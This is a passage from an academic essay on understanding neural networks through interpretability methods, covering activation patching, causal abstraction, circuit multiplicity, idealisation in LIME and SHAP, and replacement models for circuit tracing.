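6. Repeat the experiment for the other places of interest.

If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the activity at that place carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), copying the activity at one layer and one piece of the word "Colosseum" was enough to change a large model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

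The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Copying activity from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the network represents the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would show where it selects which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve. Switching off a component could disturb any of these functions, and the researcher would not know which.

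A researcher can also patch in either direction, and the two directions test different things. Copying activity from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the answer "Rome", while copying activity from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether the activity it replaces was necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

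Their simplest illustration has two components, A and B, that feed into a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone doesn't fix the answer, because B is still wrong, but disrupting A alone ruins it. If the third needs only one of them, restoring A fixes the answer, and disrupting A does no harm because B is enough. A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore conclude that A didn't matter when it did.

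Real networks contain backups of this kind. In some language models, when researchers disable a component that normally does a job, another component starts doing it. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled component seemed much less important than it was. This is a problem for anyone who applies Woodward's test to one component at a time. By that test, the model's answer hardly depends on the component, because it would hardly change without it, even though the component normally produces it. To discover this, a researcher has to ask what would happen if both components were disabled.

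Results also hold only for the kinds of prompts tested. A single patch supports an even narrower claim, about one place in the network and one pair of prompts. It doesn't show that the network stores the information only there, or that the same place matters for other landmarks. Linnemann and Michels want people to grasp limits like these along with the dependencies, but the output of a patching experiment doesn't show them.

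### Testing a whole hypothesis

Patching can show that a place in the network matters without showing what the network does there. Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about the steps a network follows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into three stages. Researchers first write down a simple causal model that might explain the network's behaviour. They then search for places in the network that might correspond to the model's variables. Finally, they make the same change to the causal model and the network and check whether the outputs agree.

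Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and gives their total. The hypothesis is that it adds a and b, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds c. The researchers suspect that a particular group of units stores the sum. To test this, they could:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6, and if the hypothesis is right, the units hold 1 + 2 = 3.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activity of the same units, which should now hold 4 + 5 = 9.
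3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity of those units with the saved activity.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. The hypothesis says that the network will add the new sum, 9, to the old c, 3, and output 12.

The number 12 is the wrong answer to both original sums, so a network would be unlikely to produce it unless something like the hypothesis were true. If the network still gave 6, those units would seem to play no part in the calculation. An output of 15 would suggest they hold the total of all three numbers, and 9 would suggest they hold just a or just b.

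However, one swap is not enough. If the units held b + c instead, the network would add 5 + 6 = 11 to the old a, which is 1, and also output 12. A swap with (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses, because the output would still be 12 if the units held a + b but 1 + 12 = 13 if they held b + c. If each number is a single digit, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues call the simple model an abstraction of the network only if its outputs match the network's for every pair and the place that stores c passes the same kind of test.

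A successful swap shows that the units hold the sum and that the network uses it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model trained to read something from a network's activity, but a probe can find information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested the hypothesis that BERT works out how the phrases in the two sentences relate and then combines the results. Probes found information about the relation between the objects of the two sentences in almost every place tested, but swaps found only a few places where that information affected the answer.

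Perfect agreement is unlikely in a network that has learned a difficult task. For BERT, the researchers looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap agreed with the hypothesis. They found a group of significant size for most steps of the hypothesis. The groups were much smaller for a different kind of network, which got 46% of the test questions right, compared with BERT's 88%.

A simpler measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that come out as the hypothesis predicts:

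accuracy = swaps on which the network and the hypothesis agree ÷ all swaps tried

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which interchange intervention accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy. A small network takes two inputs, each true or false, and gives the right output for all four combinations. The hypothesis has two internal variables, and each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for 32 swaps in total. The network agrees with the hypothesis on 26 of the 32, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. After further training aimed at the swaps, it scores 100%, but its ordinary behaviour stays the same, so someone with only a table of inputs and outputs could not tell the two versions apart.

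### What a high score leaves open

A score of 100% on every possible swap means the hypothesis is a correct simplification of the network's causal workings. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats lower scores as degrees of approximation. But researchers can usually test only a sample of inputs, and a different hypothesis may score equally well.

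A hypothesis can also fail in a pattern that is not visible in its average score. Suppose the adding hypothesis scores 95%. The failures might be scattered at random, or they might include every case where a + b is greater than 16. Someone who knew only the score would rely on the hypothesis for 9 + 8 as confidently as for 1 + 2.

The score measures how well a hypothesis fits a network, not whether a reader has grasped the hypothesis. An auditor who hears that an explanation of the chatbot's refusals scored 95% may still be unable to apply the explanation to a new prompt.

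There is little evidence yet about what people learn from experiments of this kind. Lincroft and colleagues gave 61 people with no formal background in AI either a tool for running patches or an established tool that displays the parts of a language model. The patching group then answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, and the other group answered 8.66, but the difference was too uncertain to show which tool helped people learn more. The questions were about how language models generate text, not how to interpret a patch, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether people understood what their patches meant.

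Learning that two things are independent may well be a form of understanding, as Dellsén argues, but only for a person who can recognise that the experiment has shown this. The participants' experience suggests that beginners might not. One participant who had spent a long time on patching did not think they had got it to work. When a patch changes nothing, a researcher learns that the information is probably somewhere else, but a beginner cannot rule out a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

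A more direct test would be to explain the adding hypothesis to people and ask them to predict the network's output after a swap. Those who have grasped the hypothesis should be able to answer 12 and work out the answer for a pair of inputs they have not seen. They should also have some idea what to conclude if the network outputs 15. Linnemann and Michels would presumably also ask them which inputs the hypothesis has not been tested on.

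## When several explanations fit the same network

A researcher who draws a circuit diagram usually assumes that the network has parts with their own functions, and that the diagram shows the only way the network produces the behaviour. There are good reasons to doubt both. If either is false, it is less clear what someone understands by grasping the diagram.

### Studying a network like an organism

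Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study sufficiently complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Most work in explainable AI answers one question at a time with one method, such as a heatmap for a single image. Kästner and Crook think this approach cannot show how a system works as a whole.

CLIP is a network that matches images with text. When people stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap might show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both pictures and written words, which explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict similar ones.

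Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how to look for mechanisms of this kind. Decomposition breaks a behaviour down into simpler functions, and localisation finds the part of the network that performs each one. Recomposition then builds a working model out of these parts. Rabiza and Kästner and Crook all use the same case, a study of how the image network InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers in that study:

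1. produced an image that strongly activates each unit in the first five layers, and used these images to sort the units into families, such as lines and curves
2. traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input, and found that simple detectors feed line detectors, which in turn feed curve detectors
3. tested the curve detectors on artificial images, in case they only responded to particular curved objects, and found that the colour and fill of a curve made no difference
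4. set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same steps, and found that it responded to curves much as InceptionV1 does

The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe what it does. Kästner and Crook regard the study's last step as a severe test, meaning one that a false explanation would very probably fail. The test shows that the steps described are enough to detect curves as InceptionV1 does, though a different set of steps might also have passed. The study also covers only a small part of the network. Rabiza points out that it analysed a family of ten curve detectors, while InceptionV1 has 22 layers and at least 5 million weights.

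### Whether networks come apart

Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, doubts that this strategy can work for neural networks. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts, identifies what each part does and shows how the parts together cause the behaviour.
2. Some systems have such a complex structure that they do not divide in this way.
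3. Neural networks appear to be systems of this kind, and there is empirical evidence that they are.
4. Therefore mechanistic interpretability does not give genuine mechanistic explanations of them.

Stein also presents case studies to show that central examples in the field are not mechanistic explanations.

A network would resist decomposition if, for example, a unit's effect on a chatbot's refusals changed whenever any of a hundred other units changed. A researcher could list the unit's effect in each combination, but none of these effects would be its function. Backup components, which take over when researchers disable another component, are a mild case of this dependence.

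Kästner and Crook reply to this kind of objection that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only serious attempts to decompose a given network can show how far it divides. The parts don't have to be units or layers. The curve circuit, for example, runs through several layers, and nobody designed it. Networks also contain repeated structures, so a researcher who understands the detector for one orientation of a curve more or less understands the others.

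This reply is reasonable, but it could make the claim that networks have parts impossible to refute. If any pattern can count as a part, researchers who fail to divide a network can always say they have not found the right parts yet. They therefore need tests, such as recomposition, that a badly chosen set of parts would fail.

Another possible reply is that an explanation need not be complete. Strict mechanists require an explanation to include every relevant part and operation, but Rabiza argues that a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits some details, is enough to explain AI systems. This reply works well for hardware details, which can be left out because a curve detector does the same calculation on any chip. It works less well against Stein, because in a tangled system the omitted interactions may produce the behaviour.

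Rabiza accepts that complex networks may resemble systems that do not divide into parts, and that mechanistic analysis may succeed only for small subsystems. Where it fails, researchers could try topological explanations, which explain a behaviour by the overall pattern of connections. For example, one can explain why an epidemic spread quickly by how densely people were connected, without describing what any particular person did.

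I think partial decomposability is the most plausible view. InceptionV1 can be divided into parts well enough to explain how it detects curves, but this doesn't show that its other abilities can be explained equally well this way. Someone who grasps the curve circuit understands how the network detects curves, but has only a little objectual understanding of the network as a whole.

Stein's conclusion also casts more doubt on the word "mechanistic" than on understanding. Neither the ability accounts nor Grimm's account requires an explanation to divide a system into parts with their own functions. A person can grasp what depends on what even in a tangled system, although this is very hard when nearly everything depends on everything else.

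### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a network that divides into parts may divide in more than one way. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without insisting that only one of these levels is real, and the best level depends on what they want to know. Rabiza describes a study that split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. The researchers could make the description coarser or finer by changing the number of features, and both descriptions could be correct.

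The problem is harder when the competing explanations are equally detailed. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on tasks simple enough that they could examine every candidate explanation. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit had several interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds that several ways of matching an algorithm to a network also met the field's current criteria.

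One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit in the middle of a network receives signals from two others and is inactive only when both are inactive. If activity stands for "true", the unit is true when at least one of the others is true, so it computes "or". If activity stands for "false", the unit is true only when both others are true, so it computes "and". No experiment on these three units can decide between the interpretations, because they predict the same activity in every case.

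Networks that behave identically can also have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 small networks that had learned to track whether a sequence of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were right every time. The study tested every set of hidden units in each network to find the smallest set that carried the answer, defined as succeeding in more than 90% of swaps. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

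Exhaustive searches like this quickly become impractical. The same researchers tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of 14 components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and each additional component would have doubled that number.

Larger models also seem to allow several explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that, in language models from three families, alternative groups of units were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a network that many different sets of connections add up to almost the same result. If the network's answer leads the alternatives by a wide enough margin, the small differences between these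 results do not change the output.

### Different diagrams of the same mechanism

Two circuits can look different without being rival explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They used five sets of words and word pieces, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed, and repeated the extraction three times for each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

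The circuits for different sets of words differed, and those for rare words were larger. However, connections that appeared only in the circuit for one set also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections that most sets shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences therefore don't establish that the models copy rare words in a special way. They may come from the search method, which removes connections one at a time. Where two routes do the same job, small differences in the input can determine which one it keeps.

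These tests could have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to copy from the prompt on one cue and to answer from memory, ignoring the prompt, on the other. In these models, the tests did detect that the circuits worked differently. The negative result for copying is therefore fairly convincing, although the tests could not detect very small differences or differences inside a single component.

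Other circuits may be real rivals. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports an experiment in which varying seven choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable. If a company has to file an explanation with a regulator, the explanation could therefore depend on choices that look equally defensible.

Researchers may use a circuit diagram to claim only that certain connections are enough to produce a behaviour. Two different diagrams can both be right about this. They conflict only if researchers claim that each one shows the connections the network actually relies on. A factive account of understanding can therefore accept many of these alternatives, as long as researchers do not claim too much for their diagrams.

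### Any algorithm can fit any network

The problem is greater with causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows the steps of a simple algorithm. Researchers match the network's activity to the algorithm's variables using an alignment map, a reversible function that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. They swap the values of some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back to the layer's original coordinates. Most researchers use linear maps, which do little more than rotate the coordinates.

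Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers can use any reversible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, since one could in principle number every finite string.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input is lost.
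3. In every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values the network and the algorithm can reach from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally test. Roughly, it holds because each layer still contains enough information to identify the input. The map can use this information to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then produce activity that makes the rest of the network give that output. In effect, the map does the algorithm's computation, much like a lookup table that lists every answer.

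Sutter and colleagues then checked whether such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a small network decides whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the earlier layers much better than the third. With more flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. Even in an untrained network with random weights, more than 80% of swaps produced the same output as the algorithm.

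In the other main task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that checks whether the first or second person is the giver, then names the other. With flexible maps, the algorithm scored 100% on language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the theorem does not guarantee this result, and it is very hard to believe that the models were following the algorithm.

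A perfect score on swaps means much less if researchers could choose any map. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information.

### When incompatible explanations work equally well

Two researchers might disagree about the network that adds a, b and c. One says that it adds a and b first, the other that it adds b and c first, and each has a map under which every swap gives the predicted result. On an ability account, both seem to understand the network, since they can predict its output and intervene on it successfully. On a factive account, at least one is wrong about how the network reaches the total, unless it somehow does both.

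In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept part of the ability theorist's answer. If a map gives perfect control over a network, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map. But they deny that this always makes the algorithm a good explanation. We almost never want to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs; we also want to know what the network will do with untested inputs or after further training.

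For example, suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces are alike. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the same method to work for arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits a network only through a contrived map gives no similar reason to expect the network to handle new kinds of input.

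The experiments support this. A flexible map that Sutter and colleagues fitted using one set of names failed on sentences with other names. Under an ability account, we can therefore reject many contrived explanations without first deciding whether they are true, because, like the clerk's table of prompts, they do not help anyone with new cases.

Even this test would not rule out some alternatives. The "and" and "or" interpretations of a unit agree on every new case, but they seem to be the same explanation in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The two researchers with the adding network, however, disagree about how it works. If their explanations kept agreeing on every new input and intervention, a factive theorist would have to say that one of them might misunderstand the network even though no possible experiment could show it. That position is coherent,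 but it is hard to see what the mistake would be.

### Simplicity and limits on the map

One way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest, and Geiger and colleagues give a good reason for doing so. Training a neural network tends to favour compact solutions, and it sometimes gradually replaces memorised answers with a general method. A simple algorithm is therefore more likely to be what the network learned and to hold for new inputs.

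However, the algorithm and the map both have to be simple, and researchers have no agreed way to trade the simplicity of one against that of the other. A one-line algorithm with a very complicated map is not obviously simpler than a long algorithm with a simple map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, but the simple one lets us say that the network made a mistake. The simple algorithm may well be the better explanation even though it is less accurate.

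The other option is to limit the maps, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this when they followed a language model through training. A flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start, whereas a linear map's scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. They suspect this favours linear maps but cannot justify the intuition formally. Geiger and colleagues describe a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variations of a task.

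A rule that allows only linear maps would still exclude some correct explanations, because some small networks store information in a non-linear way. It would also allow some wrong ones. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, with a somewhat more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

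Limits on the map are therefore useful, but they need support from further tests. Researchers can try the explanation on kinds of input they did not use to find the map, and repeat the whole search on a network with random weights. If the untrained network scores just as well, the score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

How much the remaining alternatives matter depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to predict a chatbot's refusals can rely on any circuit that keeps giving correct predictions for new prompts. But a developer who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions may achieve nothing by disabling one circuit if another can produce the same behaviour.

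## Understanding through simplified and partly false models

Two explanations of a network can work equally well even though they cannot both be true. In science, an explanation can also work when everyone who uses it knows that part of it is false. Philosophers call a deliberate misrepresentation that serves a purpose an idealisation. Their standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure (P), volume (V) and temperature (T) of a gas to the amount of gas (n) and a constant (R). Physicists derive it by assuming that the molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Yet someone who learns the law can explain why a sealed can may burst in a fire, and can predict the pressure of most thin, warm gases quite well.

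### Why a false assumption can help

Catherine Elgin thinks a falsehood can be part of a person's understanding. A model only has to be true enough for the purpose, and the ideal gas is true enough because it displays features that real gases have. Similarly, a paint card displays the colour a wall will be without otherwise resembling the wall.

The philosopher Michael Strevens ties understanding more closely to truth. On his account, a model's false assumption shows which factors make no difference to what is being explained. Every physicist knows that the attraction between molecules is not exactly zero, so setting it to zero is a vivid way of saying that it hardly affects the pressure, and this lesson is true.

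Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, argues that idealisations also leave out things that do make a difference. Fleisher describes one of Potochnik's examples, about vampire bats. A bat that fails to feed one night may get regurgitated blood from another bat, and biologists explain this habit with a repeated game in which sharing benefits a bat as long as others share in return. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how a trait spreads, but including them would make it harder to see the causal pattern the biologists want to isolate.

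Strevens and Potochnik therefore differ on what a reader can infer when a simplified model omits a factor. On Strevens's account, the reader can conclude that the factor doesn't matter. Potochnik's account doesn't support that conclusion, because a model may omit a factor that matters in order to isolate a pattern.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that all these accounts give falsehoods too much credit. For gases, physicists also have a far more accurate equation:

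PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C corrects for interactions between triplets, and so on. If the same amount of gas fills ten times the volume, B/V falls to a tenth and C/V² to a hundredth. In a thin, warm gas the corrections almost disappear, leaving the ideal gas law. A physicist can therefore discover that the interactions are irrelevant without assuming that they don't exist.

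If the corrections had remained large, assuming that gas particles don't interact would have misled people. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that only the true parts of an idealised model add to understanding, and that the false parts are merely convenient because they make calculations easier and important facts more noticeable. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by believing that gas particles are a community that has banished him. The belief helps these people reach a truth, but it would be strange to say that the belief itself has any value as knowledge.

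Sullivan and Khalifa argue that understanding a model is different from understanding the thing it is about, and that people confuse the two when they object that an accurate model is no use to those who cannot follow it. They accept that people may need to understand the model in order to understand the thing.

The objection has more force for neural networks than for gases. A physicist can work with either equation, but the fully accurate model of a language model is the language model itself, which nobody can follow. A simplified model may be the only way to understand anything about it. Still, Sullivan and Khalifa seem to be right that what people learn from the simplified model must be true of the network. This is easier to accept if we distinguish a model from the claims people draw from it, because a model that is false as a whole can support many true claims.

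### A linear model of a network

LIME, the surrogate method, shows how this can work. To explain why a network rejected a loan application, LIME does roughly the following:

1. It makes many altered copies of the application, for example with a different income or amount of debt.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the decision.
3. It fits a linear equation to these decisions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.
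4. It reports which features have the largest weights in the equation.

Suppose a simple network takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs their product, xy. Near the point (2, 3), the linear function 3x + 2y − 6 approximates the network well. At (2, 3) the product is 6. Increasing x by a small amount adds 3 times that amount to the product, because y is 3, and increasing y by a small amount adds 2 times that amount, because x is 2. This gives 6 + 3(x − 2) + 2(y − 3), which simplifies to 3x + 2y − 6.

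| Input | Network (xy) | Linear equation (3x + 2y − 6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (2.1, 3.1) | 6.51 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| (5, 5) | 25 | 19 | 6 |

The difference is always (x − 2)(y − 3), so it is tiny when both numbers are close to their original values and grows when both move away. The linear equation is wrong about how the network works, since it adds where the network multiplies. In the equation, the effect of x is the same whatever y is, which is never true of multiplication. But a person can use the equation without believing that the network adds. They can take from it only the true claim that, near (2, 3), a small change in x matters about one and a half times as much as the same change in y.

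The same person would be wrong to think that x matters more in general, because y matters more near (3, 2), where the best linear equation is 2x + 3y − 6.

### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics think that methods like LIME cannot explain a network at all. Babic, Gerke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods produce after-the-fact rationales which need not be the actual reasons for a prediction, and that they give people "ersatz understanding". Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it as follows:

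1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the network.
2. The surrogate sometimes gives a different output from the network.
3. A surrogate with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore such surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that the surrogate has both faults. If a simple model matched the network perfectly, people could use it instead of the network. He rejects the third step because people learn from the ideal gas law, which has the same two faults.

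This comparison only helps if LIME's falsehoods resemble those of the gas law, and Fleisher argues they do in three ways. They simplify, because a person could work out LIME's linear equation with pen and paper. They mark features that make no difference by giving them a weight of zero or by greying out parts of an image. And they focus on one causal pattern, the effect of small changes, which is usually what someone whose application was rejected wants to know about.

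In the example of xy, the best linear equation near (2, 0) is 2y, which gives x a weight of zero. This is correct for small changes, because multiplying a number close to zero by 2.1 instead of 2 makes almost no difference. At (2.1, 0.1), the network gives 0.21 and the equation gives 0.2. But x matters a great deal once y is large, and a flag can be used to tell people this.

In a LIME report, a weight of zero could mean that the network does not use a feature at all, or that the feature has no effect on this application unless it changes a lot. On the first reading, the zero is a flag in Strevens's sense, and on the second, it isolates a pattern in Potochnik's. Fleisher finds both in LIME and counts both as benefits, but a reader who cannot tell which one applies may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct report.

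Fleisher admits that a simple model can just be wrong, so the three features are only evidence of a good idealisation. The model must also fit the network's behaviour and make useful predictions. He accepts that many current uses of these methods may not meet this standard, partly because LIME often disagrees with SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input features.

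The reply answers the general objection, because a model that computes differently from a network can still support true claims about the network. But the reply gives no reason to trust any particular report, and Babic, Gerke and colleagues were worried about false reports that look reasonable.

### Telling idealisation from deception

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) tries to identify which distortions can fairly be compared to those in the ideal gas law. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This made farms appear responsible for a disproportionate share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the assumption. The assumption was no more false than the gas law's assumption that molecules do not interact, but it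 distorted something that mattered to the question being asked.

Sullivan's framework evaluates an explanation in stages. The explanation needs an appropriate purpose and a good reason for using the kind of idealisation it uses for that purpose. It must then pass a test that reflects the standards for that kind of idealisation. Finally, the people who receive the explanation must understand its purpose and limits.

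For LIME and SHAP, Sullivan assumes that the relevant standard is the one Strevens describes, under which a model may distort only what makes no difference. Sullivan considers three possible tests of this:

| Test | What it requires | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The surrogate gives the same output as the network for every input | The surrogate may reach the same outputs for other reasons |
| Elimination | The network's decision stays the same after removing any features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant | Someone has to repeat the test for each decision |
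| Prob | One of the other tests succeeds with more than a chosen probability | People may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one |

LIME and SHAP fail the map test. In one comparison of feature-importance methods that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly used the elimination test. However, Slack and colleagues manipulated LIME and SHAP so that their explanations hid the most important feature, which suggests that these methods do not reliably pass that test either.

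The map test seems too strict as Sullivan states it. The ideal gas law would fail it too, since the law gives wrong answers at high pressure, where Sullivan says physicists need a different law. A fairer test would be whether a surrogate matches the network within the range it is meant for. The equation 3x + 2y − 6 passes this test if x and y stay within 0.1 of the original values and an error of 0.01 is acceptable. LIME is only meant to work near one input, so its failures elsewhere matter little unless someone uses it there.

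The elimination test is closer to what a rejected applicant needs. If LIME attributes the decision to income and debt alone, removing the applicant's age and postcode should not change the decision. But the tester has to replace whatever is removed with some other input, and the network may respond to the replacement, such as a grey patch over part of a photograph.

Counterfactual explanations describe a small change that would have reversed a decision. Their advocates point out that they cannot be false, since they come from running the network. Sullivan replies that someone still has to choose which changes to mention, and that the right choice depends on the explanation's purpose. If a loan application was rejected mainly because of the applicant's sex, an explanation of the decision has to say so. Good advice on how to get a loan next time would leave this out, because the applicant cannot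 act on it, and so can conceal the reason for the decision.

Advice also has to account for how features affect one another outside the network. Suppose the network would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been higher. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job will also have spent less time with their employer, which may make the network less likely to approve the loan. Sullivan reports that most work on such advice doesn't even aim for a causal model of these effects, and regards this as a failure of idealisation.

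As one remedy, Sullivan suggests using several flawed methods together, as chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions. This makes deception harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP. But there is no agreed way to combine conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once may confuse ordinary users. This remedy is probably better suited to engineers who audit a model.

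### Toy models of a whole network

LIME explains one decision at a time. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends very simple surrogates for a whole network, such as a short decision tree or list of rules. He compares them to the toy models that scientists use to get a basic understanding of complicated phenomena, but says they fit neither of the two usual categories of idealisation.

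Scientists use Galilean idealisations to make a problem manageable until they have better mathematics or faster computers, and aim to remove them eventually. Páez points out that removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would give back the opaque model it was supposed to explain. Aristotelian idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference, as Strevens requires. Páez thinks surrogates cannot do this either, because many surrogates with different features and weights may be equally accurate, and no known truth would decide between them.

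This goes too far, because researchers can settle many such disagreements by running the network on any input. If one surrogate uses an applicant's debts and another uses the postcode, researchers can change the postcode, leave the debts alone and see whether the network's output changes. Several surrogates may still pass every test that researchers have time to run, but this is the familiar problem of several explanations fitting the same evidence.

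Páez holds that people show understanding through successful use, so he judges a toy surrogate by what it helps them do. The surrogate must come reasonably close to the original model's performance, and user studies must show that people can understand it. One of his examples is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque model for predicting diabetes. People who used the tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who used a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could use such a tree to see that lower cholesterol and less tobacco together would change how the model classifies them. He accepts that the tree gives no causal information about the disease itself, although it may suggest what to investigate.

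Another example shows why the first condition needs to be more precise. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 cases to develop a simple checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only two features, age and previous failures to appear in court, but did as well as a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) trained on 64 features. This is a good reason to use the checklist instead of the forest, but much weaker evidence that the checklist explains the forest. Two models that are each right about 90% of defendants may be wrong about different people, and so disagree about as many as 20%. To help people understand an opaque model, a surrogate has to match that model's outputs, including its mistakes.

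Páez also argues that people need some understanding of the whole model before they can make sense of explanations of single decisions. A LIME report describes what mattered near one point, but a person with no idea of how the model works elsewhere cannot tell how far to generalise from it. The function xy supports this argument, because a person who knows that the network multiplies can work out the right linear equation for any point, while someone who knows only the equation for (2, 3) cannot.

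### Replacing parts of a language model

Researchers who study a network's internal workings also build simplified substitutes for it, so working inside the network instead of imitating it from outside may not avoid the charge of rationalisation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that the AI company Anthropic uses to diagram how a language model produces an output.

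Each layer of such a model usually consists mainly of attention components, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which then process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues build a "replacement model" by keeping the original attention components and replacing the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder". This is a separate network trained to give nearly the same outputs as the MLPs using features, of which only a small number are active at any time. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

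With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of tests. The tests were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only cases in which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors in one layer also affect later layers. Even so, this level of disagreement means that the replacement model differs substantially from the original.

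To explain the output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version for that prompt alone. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to what the transcoder did not reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information from, and the factors that rescale its activity. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

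The error terms guarantee the perfect match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. A similar correction works for the linear equation for xy. At (2.1, 3.1) the equation gives 6.5 instead of 6.51, so adding 0.01 makes it exact there. At (5, 5), however, the corrected equation gives 19.01, and the right answer is 25. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar comparison with approximations in calculus, which agree with a function near one point and diverge from it elsewhere.

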